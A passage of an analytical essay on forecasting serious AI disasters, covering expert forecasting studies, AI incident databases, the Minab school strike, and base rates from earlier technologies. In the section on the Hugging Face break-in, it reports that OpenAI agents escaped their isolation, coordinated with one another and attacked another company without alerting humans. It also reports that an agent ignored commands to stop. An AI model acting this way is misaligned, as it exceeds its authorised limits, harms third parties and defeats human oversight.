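| Single warning shot | 17% | 32% | 22% | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots, ten minutes | 9% | 37% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots, one hour | 5% | 17% | 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
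| AI cyberattacks | 20% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

The two groups disagreed most sharply about whether a disaster would lead to a worse one. Any pair of escalating warning shots would include an event large enough to be a single warning shot. Dividing the median forecast for an escalating pair by the median for a single warning shot suggests that the worried group thought a single warning shot had about an even chance (9/17) of being part of an escalating pair, while the sceptics thought it had about a 7% chance (0.2/3). Sceptics expected people to react to the first disaster and prevent the next. One, whom the report calls James, wrote that "essentially humans act like an immune system."

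The worried group gave a single warning shot a 17% chance, well below the 40% that Metaculus forecasters later gave the stricter of their two malfunction questions. The Metaculus question has a later deadline and a lower death threshold, which both make a yes more likely, but its damage threshold is 20 times as high, and its forecasters hadn't been picked for their pessimism.

AI-assisted cyberattacks would barely change either group's view of existential risk. LEAP's forecasters named cyberattacks among the most likely causes of a serious AI disaster, so if they are right, the first disaster may not change people's opinions about existential risk much.

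### Ten minutes and an hour

After thinking for ten minutes, the median worried participant would have raised their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe to 37% if escalating warning shots happened. After an hour, the median estimate was 17% if the warning shots happened, which was lower than if they didn't.

Part of this change comes from how few people answered. Six of the eight worried participants who answered the quick version said the event would make them more worried. Of the seven who answered the longer one, three would become more worried and four less. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so one person's change of mind could move it a long way. Like LEAP's, these medians don't describe a single consistent person. The worried group's one-hour figures, 17% and 23.4%, are both below its starting 25%, although a consistent person's overall forecast has to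 fall between their two conditional ones.

Participants may also have imagined different disasters. Two computer failures costing $1 billion and $10 billion would qualify, and so would two epidemics that killed 10,000 and 100,000 people. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone who already thinks AI is dangerous will probably picture a worse event than a sceptic, so two people can answer the same question differently even if they would react identically to the same disaster.

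### Why a disaster can raise or lower the forecast

Small samples are only part of the explanation. A disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, which should raise a forecast of catastrophe, but it may also lead people to take precautions, which should lower it.

Suppose a worried forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced AI will be hard to control. She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50% if it is and zero if it is not, so her overall forecast is 20%. She puts the chance of an early disaster at 12% if AI is hard to control and 2% if it is not.

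In 1,000 possible futures that match her beliefs, AI is hard to control in 400, and 48 of those have an early disaster. AI is easy to control in the other 600, and 12 of those have one. AI is therefore hard to control in 48 of the 60 futures with an early disaster, or 80%. If nobody takes precautions, half of those 48 end in catastrophe, which is 24 of the 60, so seeing an early disaster would double her forecast of catastrophe to 40%.

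Suppose instead that the disaster leads to precautions that cut the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 20% when AI is hard to control. About 10 of the 60 futures, or 16%, then end in catastrophe. That is lower than the 19% she would give if no disaster happened.

A sceptic might agree with her about everything except the chance that AI will be hard to control, which he puts at 0.2%. The same arithmetic gives these forecasts of catastrophe.

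| What happens | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| No early disaster | 19% | 0.09% |
| Early disaster, no precautions | 40% | 0.6% |
| Early disaster, strong precautions | 16% | 0.24% |

With strong precautions, the same disaster lowers her forecast and raises his. She already thought it fairly likely that AI was hard to control, so the disaster only doubles her forecast, from 20% to 40%, while it multiplies his by about six. The precautions then cut both forecasts by 60%, which brings hers down to 16% but leaves his at more than twice its starting level. This may explain why, in the one-hour version of the study, the sceptics' median rose thirteenfold while the worried group's fell.

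Participants reasoned this way. A sceptic called Blake said that a limited warning shot could reduce the risk if it raised enough alarm, but that he would become more worried if the harm continued or escalated. Escalating warning shots are such a case, because a second, larger disaster suggests that people failed to learn from the first. They would also show that the sceptics had been wrong about how dangerous AI would be by 2030 and how well society would respond.

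The study took place just after GPT-4 came out, when politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their forecasts of catastrophe over the eight weeks, and three of them gave the policy response as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%.

The study gives a rough idea of how much precautions might be worth. All 11 said they would be less worried if the United States adopted at least five of 12 proposed AI policies by the end of 2030, with a median forecast of 18% if it did and 28% if it did not. That is a reduction of about a third. In the worked example, precautions must cut the worried forecaster's risk by a little over half to outweigh the bad news from the disaster, so five policies would not be enough. (The comparison is loose, because a conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of the policies.)

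### How little a disaster question would settle

The researchers scored each question by how much its answer would change a person's forecast on average, weighted by how likely each answer was. They expressed the score as a percentage of what the person would learn from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The one-hour question on escalating warning shots scored 0.22% for the median worried participant and 0.01% for the median sceptic. The event would alarm sceptics, but they were almost sure it wouldn't happen, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

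One question that scored better was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It scored 1.35% for the worried group and 0.90% for the sceptics, but the researchers calculated that its answer would shrink a typical gap between a sceptic and a worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

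Most of that reduction would come from a "no", which would make the worried participants slightly less worried. A period without disasters would have a similar but weaker effect. If no escalating warning shots happen by 2030, the worried group's median forecast of catastrophe would still be above 23%.

### Administrative disempowerment

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's other study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each first estimated the chance that AI would help reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly change this estimate, and the researchers turned these suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

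One of these questions describes an early disaster that might kill nobody. An "administrative disempowerment warning shot" happens if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of the following:

- freeze assets for more than a year, affecting at least 1% of the population or 0.5% of GDP;
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months;
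- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months;
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

For example, if fraud-detection software wrongly locked 100,000 people in a country of 10 million out of their savings for more than a year, this would qualify. Under most disaster questions on Metaculus and Manifold, it would count only if it also caused enough deaths or economic damage.

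Eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions were, using the same percentage score as in the adversarial collaboration. The question about administrative disempowerment averaged 3.55%, the second-highest score among the 13 questions that the researchers compared with popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The best platform question scored 0.28%. The researchers also list the administrative disempowerment question among those the experts found particularly informative.

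A high score can mean that the event would make people either more or less worried, as the worked example shows. The question with the highest score, 6.34%, avoids this ambiguity because it describes AI causing deaths on a large scale *and* people failing to respond effectively. That failure removes the main reason a disaster would lower anyone's forecast.

The experts' figures also need care because the experts did not all answer the same questions. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divided each expert's estimate if an event happened by that expert's original estimate, averaged these ratios and multiplied the result by the whole group's average estimate of 17%. This method is biased towards increases. If one expert would double her estimate and another would halve his, the average ratio is 1.25 and the combined estimate rises to 21%, even though the two changes should cancel out. With only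 a few experts per question, one who would react strongly could determine whether the whole group's estimate appears to rise or fall.

The superforecasters' scores are averages too, so one or two high answers among the eight could account for much of the 3.55%. In the adversarial collaboration, the average score for each participant's most informative question was about twice the median in both groups, so a few people seem to expect to learn far more than the rest.

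### What a few dozen people in 2023 can show

Neither study can show what experts in general believe. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between 5% and 0.25% for escalating warning shots partly reflects whom they invited. The experts in the conditional-trees study were all highly concerned about existential risk from AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so differences between the two groups could come from prior opinions, training or forecasting skill.

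Small groups are better at showing how people reason. Four of the seven worried participants in the one-hour version would lower their estimates after a disaster, and even one careful forecaster who would do so is enough to show that the view is possible. The adversarial collaboration also suggests that the two sides would look for different evidence. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. Apart from that, sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power, while the worried group cared most about alignment research.

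Both studies ended in 2023, so neither shows how forecasts changed in response to the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 and their break-ins. One of the collaboration's questions was whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it sought power in one of several ways, including by hacking on its own initiative. The worried group gave this a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026, but stopping a group of agents may not count as disabling the system that runs them. If it does, the sceptics' answers imply that they would double their forecast of existential catastrophe to 0.2%.

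## The record of AI harms since 2022

The record of AI harms has grown quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and now includes the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the recorded harms are scams, fake images and embarrassing errors. One air strike killed more than 150 people, but no event so far is clearly a serious AI disaster. The events that AI mainly caused did much less harm than the worst events, which had other main causes.

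### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in November 2020. Members of the public submit news stories about AI harms and near misses, and editors merge the stories about each event into one entry. Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) reported that the number of incidents rose by about 50% a year between 2022 and 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives totals of 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%.

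The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* gives the monitor's count as 435 for January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. That average is about 3,900 a year, more than ten times the AIID's total for 2025. The OECD's rules are much looser, since the monitor also counts hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. One entry from September 2026 is a news story in which China's minister of state security warned about the dangers of AI.

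MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify about 1,600 existing AIID entries by cause and type, and to rate the severity of each in ten categories of harm. According to the tracker, the number of high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people to risk rose sharply in 2024. However, a faulty app with more than a million users could qualify without hurting many of them. Booth cites the tracker's finding that reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025.

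The severity ratings are not very reliable. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two experts separately rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched or beat that score when the researchers compared them with the experts' final, agreed ratings, but that is a low score to match. A death toll is easier to establish than a severity score, so the ratings matter more for following trends in smaller harms than for finding a disaster.

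### Why the counts rise

Some of the growth in recorded incidents comes from how editors search for them. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), the database's editor, writes that reports of fake videos during Kosovo's election led him to search older local news for earlier cases. Fifteen of the 148 entries the database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. That is about a tenth of the new entries, for a country of fewer than two million people, and it is a poor measure of how much AI harm happens there.

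Late additions also change the totals for past years. At least 47 of those 148 entries describe events before 2026, including 37 from 2025. If the 2025 figure of 362 counts incidents by the date they happened, three months of additions have already raised it by about 10%.

Journalists also cover AI more than they used to. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so its rising count could reflect more coverage. The falling share doesn't prove that AI is getting safer, because much of the extra news is about money and new products. More people are also exposed to AI. Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, according to ComplexDiscovery, so the number of incidents could rise even if the risk per user fell.

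Other problems lower the count. Atherton told Booth that reported incidents are a fraction of the harms people experience, because journalists cover only some of them and the public submits only some of that coverage. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, adds that news coverage favours dramatic events and that gradual harms, such as the effects of AI companions on relationships, rarely appear as incidents. An event that killed 50 people would almost certainly reach the news, but journalists might not learn that AI had played a part.

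### The school in Minab

The deadliest recorded event that people have seriously blamed on AI happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, when two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That is more than three times the 50-death threshold.

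The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American records still listed it as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Maven, a Palantir program that gathers intelligence and helps officers choose targets, then recommended the site for attack. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation that relied on people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

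The case for blaming AI rests mostly on how much it sped up planning and how much staff trusted it. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff expected the program to flag outdated intelligence. Slower planning would have left more time to notice a school with a playground, walls and its own entrance.

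On the other side, the fatal mistake was in a record that people had failed to update, and people approved the strike. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources familiar with the events who also blame people. Even without Maven, reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

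On this evidence AI contributed to the strike but was not its main cause, so the strike was not a serious AI disaster. It fits Hoffmann's category "failures of human oversight", in which a team of people and machines fails together. This conclusion could change when the Pentagon publishes its findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intended to wait until after the American elections. If the inquiry found that planners would never have chosen the site without Maven's recommendation, the case for AI as the main cause would be much stronger.

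The LEAP survey opened nearly three months later, so a strike that fits a broad reading of "AI-driven" had already happened when the experts gave their 62% forecast. By then, *The Washington Post* had reported that Maven was generating and ranking targets, but perhaps most of the panel had not connected the strike with AI.

### Deaths linked to chatbots, vehicles and a missed warning

Eleven of the AIID entries from May to July 2026 involve chatbots and violence, self-harm or similar dangers. They include claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025, and that OpenAI failed to intervene in conversations that preceded a Canadian woman's suicide. Other entries describe stalking, a suicide attempt and an 11-year-old's exposure to sexual and violent content. In each death or attack, a person made the final decision, so it is hard to say how much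 the chatbot contributed. The deaths and attacks were also separate events, so chatbots with hundreds of millions of users could contribute to more than 50 deaths over several years without any single event that meets a disaster question's criteria.

Accidents involving automated vehicles have each had few victims. A robotaxi in the Chinese city of Zhuzhou struck two pedestrians in December 2025, and the city suspended the service. In Texas, a Tesla crashed into a home and killed someone, and the driver said the car's driver-assistance system was on. In April 2026, several Waymo robotaxis reportedly drove into closed construction zones in Arizona and California, a small-scale example of how a fault shared by many vehicles could kill 50 people on the road.

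The entry linked to by far the most deaths concerns Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones. In February 2023 the system reportedly underestimated the first large earthquake in southern Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The disaster killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey. If accurate warnings would have saved even one in a thousand of them, the failure led to more than 50 deaths. But most forecasting questions count only deaths that would not have happened without the AI, and these would not qualify because nobody would have had a phone warning at all without the system.

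### Fraud, cyberattacks and the break-in at Hugging Face

The largest single AI-assisted fraud in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cost its victim $25.6 million. About 40 frauds of that size would add up to $1 billion. The AI Incident Database also lists a platform, said to use AI, that served scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds, but that money came from many separate victims. Americans alone reported almost $21 billion in losses from all cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so total losses from AI-enabled fraud may well exceed $1 billion a year, though no single fraud comes close to that amount.

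AI-assisted cyberattacks have so far been more notable for how attackers used AI than for the damage they caused. Anthropic disrupted the espionage campaign that used Claude Code and disclosed it in November 2025. In July 2026 a criminal group reportedly used a language model to run a ransomware attack on a company's database. Simon Mylius, who works on MIT's tracker, told Booth that he expects many more attacks, with significant combined financial losses. Combined losses would not resolve a forecast question about a single event either.

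The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest case in which AI systems themselves chose to do harm. Globaia's *Already Happening* summarises an independent investigation by two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's live systems. Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions, and a few considered alerting a human, but none did.

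The harm was a compromise of one company's systems. Nobody died, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, thought the behaviour was more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with what models had done six months earlier. That is a judgement about what the agents might do next, but the resolution of a forecasting question about a disaster depends only on what they did. The database's count of 11 agent-related entries for those three months excludes several other developments involving agents that became public near the end of July, after the cutoff for Atherton's roundup.

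The table applies the two tests, size and cause, to the largest events and groups of events.

| Event | Harm | 50 deaths or $1 billion at once? | Mainly caused by AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab school strike, 2026 | At least 157 deaths | Yes | No, on present evidence |
| Missed earthquake alerts, 2023 | Over 50,000 deaths in the earthquake | Yes, for the earthquake | No |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | One death or one attack per case | No | Disputed in each case |
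| Automated-vehicle crashes | A few casualties each | No | In some cases |
| Largest AI-assisted fraud cited | $25.6 million | No | No, criminals planned it |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | One company's systems compromised | No | Yes |

### Forecasts that have come due

Few questions about AI disasters have reached their deadlines. These are the main ones, along with two about warnings.

| Question | Deadline | Forecast | Result |
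|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: major cyberattack that uses a language model | End of 2024 | 0.4% at the close | No |
| Metaculus: AI cyberattack causes an infrastructure disaster over $1 billion | End of 2024 | About 1% | No |
| Manifold, Eterevsky: 100 deaths or $1 billion of losses | End of 2025 | 15% in July 2025, 8% in October | No qualifying event known |
| Manifold: "first real AI safety incident" | End of 2025 | 48% | Depends on one columnist's verdict |
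| Manifold, Gao: a warning shot that changes developers' behaviour | 20 October 2026 | 18% in December 2025 | Unclear |

The three disaster questions were all easy to get right. If the forecasts were correct and the outcomes independent, the chance that none of the events would happen was 0.996 × 0.99 × 0.85, or about 84%. (The 0.85 uses Eterevsky's price from July 2025, with half a year left.) Someone who had called all three events impossible would therefore have gained only a 1.2 to 1 advantage over these forecasters.

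### What two quiet years show

The Metaculus question on AI malfunctions is a better test because its forecasters gave a high probability. Their median of 75% in January 2025 is equivalent to a constant risk of about 18% a year until 2032.

The chance of two years without an event is then 0.82 × 0.82, or about 67%. A sceptic's forecast of 25% for the whole period implies a yearly risk of 4%, and so a 92% chance of two years without an event. If 2026 ends without a qualifying malfunction, the evidence will favour the sceptic by 92 to 67, or about 1.4 to 1. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should then give the sceptic's a 58% chance.

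Even the whole seven years would not settle the matter.

| Quiet years since January 2025 | Chance according to the 75% forecast | Chance according to the 25% forecast | Evidence for the lower forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 92% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 45% | 85% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 7 | 25% | 75% | 3 to 1 |

These figures assume a constant risk, but most people who expect a disaster think the risk is growing as AI spreads. If the risk instead doubles every year and the total by 2032 stays at 75%, the first two years hold only 3/127 of the total risk, and the 75% forecaster would have given them about a 97% chance of passing without a disaster. The evidence then favours the sceptic by less than 1.03 to 1.

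An event can also take a long time to classify. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab remained secret for months after investigators had largely finished it. The strike probably wouldn't count for the Metaculus question whatever the inquiry concluded, because the question excludes negligence and requires the AI to malfunction. Maven seems to have worked as designed on bad data. But a power failure or hospital error could easily leave the same doubt about AI's role, and a question might resolve "no" too early.

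### Whether small incidents predict large ones

Small incidents are easier to base a forecast on than disasters because there is far more data on them. A forecast fitted to the AIID's records projects that the number of recorded incidents a year will be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. It uses Poisson regression, a method for modelling counts of events, and assumes that the expected total grows by a constant factor each year, though that factor can change around 2021. The model gives recent years more weight, and its 90% range comes from running many randomised versions.

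Starting from the 362 incidents in 2025, the forecast implies roughly 2,200 to 4,000 in 2030. That requires growth of 43% to 62% a year, which would continue the growth of 2022 to 2025 for another five years. In tests on 2022 to 2024, the method didn't always beat a simple average of recent years, though it did much better in 2024, when the count surged.

Early counts for 2026 are a little below the forecast. The database added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. These 365 entries in nine months amount to about 490 a year, roughly a third more than in 2025. The comparison is loose because many of the entries describe older events. The forecast is also limited by the need for people to find and process incidents. One person compiled about half of the reports in the database, and a team that small may be unable to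 record 4,000 incidents in 2030 however many happen.

Even a correct forecast of incidents would be a poor guide to disasters, because most recorded incidents could not have become disasters. Of the 148 entries from May to July, 95 fall under scams, political manipulation, sexual images, errors in formal records or misuse of people's identities. A fake advertisement with a politician's face can ruin its victims, but it's hard to see how a worse version would kill 50 people at once. Only 37 entries involve physical machines, agents or the powers of public authorities, including armed forces, and these most resemble the disasters LEAP's forecasters described. If deepfakes drive the growth to 2030, the total could rise elevenfold with little change in the risk of a disaster.

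Hoffmann's finding that harm so far is only weakly related to a model's general ability supports the same conclusion. Simple, single-purpose systems cause many of the recorded harms, usually because somebody deployed them carelessly. An engineered epidemic would depend on abilities that few systems had until recently, so its absence from the record is weak evidence about its future probability.

In some cases, a small incident and a large one share a mechanism. Police in Maryland and Florida allegedly arrested the wrong people after relying on matches from facial recognition software. In Minab, staff relied on a target recommendation that nobody had checked properly. In both cases, people trusted a machine's suggestion too much, and the size of the harm depended on what they were using the machine to decide. Incidents involving AI agents also became more serious within a few months. In February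 2026 an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment and ignored her commands to stop, and by July hundreds of agents were attacking another company.

Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable over time in systems as complex as modern AI. This is a reason to expect a disaster eventually, but neither the theory nor the incident record is enough to estimate a rate. If each of the AIID's first 1,618 entries had the same independent chance of being a serious AI disaster, and none was, a chance of one in 540 would still have produced that result 5% of the time. At that rate, the 2,200 to 4,000 incidents forecast for 2030 would include four to seven disasters. The true chance could just as well be a thousand times smaller, and then there would almost certainly be none. The LEAP experts' 3.9% a year and Metaculus'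 much higher rate both fall between those limits.

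## What the accident records of earlier technologies suggest

AI's record is too short to give a rate for serious disasters, so forecasters use rates from older technologies. The simplest method is to count the years each technology was in commercial use before a single event killed at least 50 people or did at least $1 billion of damage in today's money.

### Seven technologies and their first disasters

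Most of the dates and tolls below are the commonly cited ones. The nuclear figure comes from a list of the 15 costliest nuclear accidents in a draft of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015). The list gives losses in 2013 dollars and includes $6 million for each death.

| Technology | First commercial use | First event of this size | Years | How widely people used it then |
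|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1807, Hudson River | 1838, *Moselle* explosion, at least 85 deaths | 31 | About 800 American steamboats |
| Railways | 1825, Stockton and Darlington | 1842, train fire near Versailles, over 50 deaths | 17 | About 2,000 miles of line in Britain |
| Airships | 1910, German passenger flights | 1923, loss of the French navy's *Dixmude*, about 50 deaths | 13 | A handful, mostly military |
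| Jet airliners | 1952, British Comet | 1958, Tu-104 crash in the Soviet Union, 64 deaths | 6 | One type, in Soviet service |
| Synthetic ammonia plants | 1913, Oppau in Germany | 1921, Oppau explosion, over 500 deaths | 8 | Two large plants, both German |
| Nuclear power | 1956, Calder Hall in England | 1977, Beloyarsk in the Soviet Union, $3.5 billion | 21 | About 200 reactors |
| Networked software | 1989, first commercial internet providers | 2000, ILOVEYOU worm, several billion dollars | 11 | About 400 million internet users |

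Several of these intervals depend on judgement. The steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded in 1830 and killed between 30 and 60 people. If the higher toll is right, the first disaster came after 23 years instead of 31. Ohio Memory's *The Steamboat Moselle Disaster* puts the *Moselle*'s toll at 85 to 150, which passes the threshold even at the low end. The interval also depends on the starting date. Stationary steam engines were a century older than steamboats, and counting from them would make the interval more than 120 years.

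Nuclear power has the opposite problem. The costliest accidents on the 2015 list include three from 1955, before any commercial station had opened. Two were at Sellafield in England, which then made plutonium for bombs, and one was at an experimental reactor in Idaho, so the table leaves them out. If it counted the whole nuclear industry, the first disaster would come immediately.

The table uses synthetic ammonia because "chemical plants" is too broad a category to date. For software, the cost estimates for ILOVEYOU mostly cover cleanup and lost working time. A stricter standard might use NotPetya in June 2017 instead, which would make the interval 28 years. In that attack, Russian military hackers hid destructive code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies around the world and wiped their computers, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion.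 Both software events were deliberate, so they are weak evidence for forecasting questions that exclude misuse.

The Oppau explosion shows the danger of relying on a good safety record. The plant stored its fertiliser in a silo, where it set hard, and workers loosened it with small charges of dynamite. They had done this about 20,000 times without trouble. But the plant had recently changed how it made the fertiliser, and some of the material in the silo had probably become easier to detonate. The safe blasts involved the old mixture, so they were weak evidence that blasting the new one was safe.

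### Turning the table into a probability

Laplace's rule of succession turns a small number of cases into a probability. Suppose every technology has the same unknown chance, *p*, of a serious disaster within some number of years, and that before looking at any cases all values of *p* from 0 to 1 seem equally likely. If *k* of *n* technologies have had such a disaster, each value of *p* gets a weight in proportion to

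*p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

and the weighted average of *p* is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no cases at all the rule gives 1/2, and as cases accumulate it approaches the observed share.

Five of the seven technologies had a serious disaster within 20 years, so the chance for the next technology is (5 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 67%. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only seven cases, and the same calculation gives a 90% range for *p* of 40% to 89%.

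If AI's commercial life began with ChatGPT in late 2022, it will reach 20 years in 2042 and 28 years in 2050, when the LEAP survey's period ends. The four years that have already passed make no difference, because all seven technologies also went their first four years without a disaster. An earlier starting date would change this. Companies were selling AI programs that imitated human experts in the 1980s, and counting from then, AI has gone more than 40 years without a disaster, longer than any technology in the table.

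The answer also changes with the choice of class.

| Class | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven technologies above | 2 of 7, so 33% | 5 of 7, so 67% | 6 of 7, so 78% |
| The seven, plus electricity, motor vehicles and computers | 2 of 10, so 25% | 5 of 10, so 50% | 7 of 10, so 67% |
| General-purpose technologies only | 0 of 6, so 13% | 2 of 6, so 38% | 3 of 6, so 50% |
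| Software only | 0 of 5, so 14% | 1 of 5, so 29% | Too recent |

General-purpose technologies spread through most of an economy and make many other inventions possible, as people expect AI to do. The third row keeps steam, railways and networked software from the original seven and adds electricity, motor vehicles and computers. Companies began selling electric power in cities in 1882, and in 1903 an electrical fault started a fire on the Paris Métro that killed 84 people. Cars have killed far more people than any other technology here, but a few at a time, and decades passed before a single crash killed 50.

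Computers, which companies began selling in 1951, are the hardest to classify. In 1979 an airliner flew into a mountain in Antarctica, killing 257 people, after airline staff changed the route in a computer without telling the crew. The computer worked properly with data that people had mishandled, much as Maven seems to have done before the Minab strike, so the table doesn't count the crash.

The software row splits software into five kinds: business programs on mainframes, personal computer programs, networked software, cloud services and smartphone apps. Only networked software had a billion-dollar event within 20 years. Counting the CrowdStrike outage as a cloud service event, because the faulty update came through a cloud service, would raise the 29% to 43%. Any of these lists could reasonably be longer or shorter, and the figures for the same 20 years range from 29% to 67% entirely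 because the lists differ.

Under LEAP's thresholds of 50 deaths or $100 billion, Beloyarsk and ILOVEYOU no longer qualify, and steamboats crossed the threshold three years too late, which leaves four of seven cases within 28 years. Laplace's rule then gives 5/9, or 56%, close to the LEAP experts' 62% by 2050. The agreement is partly luck, since one more or one fewer case would move the answer by 11 points. The base rate and the experts' forecasts differ more over the next few years. Jets and ammonia plants both crossed LEAP's threshold within ten years, so the base rate by 2032 is 33%, about twice what the experts' answers imply for 2031.

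### Why a few accidents do most of the damage

The table counts every disaster that passes the threshold equally, though the explosion at Oppau killed about ten times as many people as the loss of the *Dixmude*. Losses vary much more in nuclear power, the technology whose losses researchers have studied most closely. In the published version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) found that Chernobyl and Fukushima had cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in their data combined. In a related paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), the ten costliest of 216 events account for about 94% of all costs.

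Statisticians call losses like these heavy-tailed. Heights are not: the tallest person in a crowd adds almost nothing to the total height. Wheatley and colleagues fitted the losses since 1980 to a Pareto distribution, in which the share of accidents that cost more than some amount *x* is

(*u*/*x*)^α

Here *u* is the smallest loss included, $20 million, and α measures how quickly accidents become rarer as losses grow. The estimated α is about 0.55, so accidents costing at least ten times as much are only about 3.5 times rarer. Out of 1,000 accidents costing at least $20 million, about 116 would cost at least $1 billion, 33 at least $10 billion and 9 at least $100 billion.

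When α is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, so in practice the average depends on the worst accident that could happen. The 2015 draft puts the average cost of an accident at $1.5 billion if nothing can be worse than Fukushima, $5.4 billion if the limit is ten times higher and about $20 billion if it is a hundred times higher. Nobody can work out which limit is right from decades of ordinary accidents.

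The nuclear curve offers a check on the two Metaculus questions about AI malfunctions. Their forecasts in October 2025 implied that nearly a third of malfunctions reaching $1 billion or 100 deaths would also reach $200 billion or 1,000 deaths. On the nuclear curve, only about 5% of billion-dollar accidents reach $200 billion, and the share is only 12% even with the heavier tail (α = 0.4) that Wheatley and colleagues fitted to the largest accidents. This comparison ignores the death thresholds, which are only a factor of ten apart, but it adds to the suspicion that the forecasters who answered the question with the higher thresholds were simply more worried.

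There is some evidence that the largest nuclear accidents are worse than even a heavy-tailed curve predicts. Such outliers are called "dragon kings" if they come from a different process than the smaller events, for instance because one failure sets off others until nobody can control them. On a scale where each point means ten times as much radiation released, Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, a Soviet accident of 1957, all lie between 7 and 8, while no other accident is much above 5. The test for this pattern gave a p-value of 0.04 but used only 15 accidents, and the equivalent tests on costs gave weaker evidence, with p-values of about 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also identifies the largest nuclear accidents as outliers, though it draws on much the same data.

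A large release doesn't always mean a large loss. Three Mile Island scored close to Chernobyl on the radiation scale but cost less than a tenth as much, by the 2015 estimates.

A falling accident rate can also be misleading. Nuclear accidents costing more than $20 million became much rarer per reactor after the 1970s, and the rate dropped again after Chernobyl. The median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail of the cost distribution grew heavier over the same period, and the two worst accidents both came after the safety reforms that followed Three Mile Island. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better controls may reduce moderate accidents but lead to more extreme ones. They also say operators may have started reporting more small accidents, which would lower the median even if safety had not improved.

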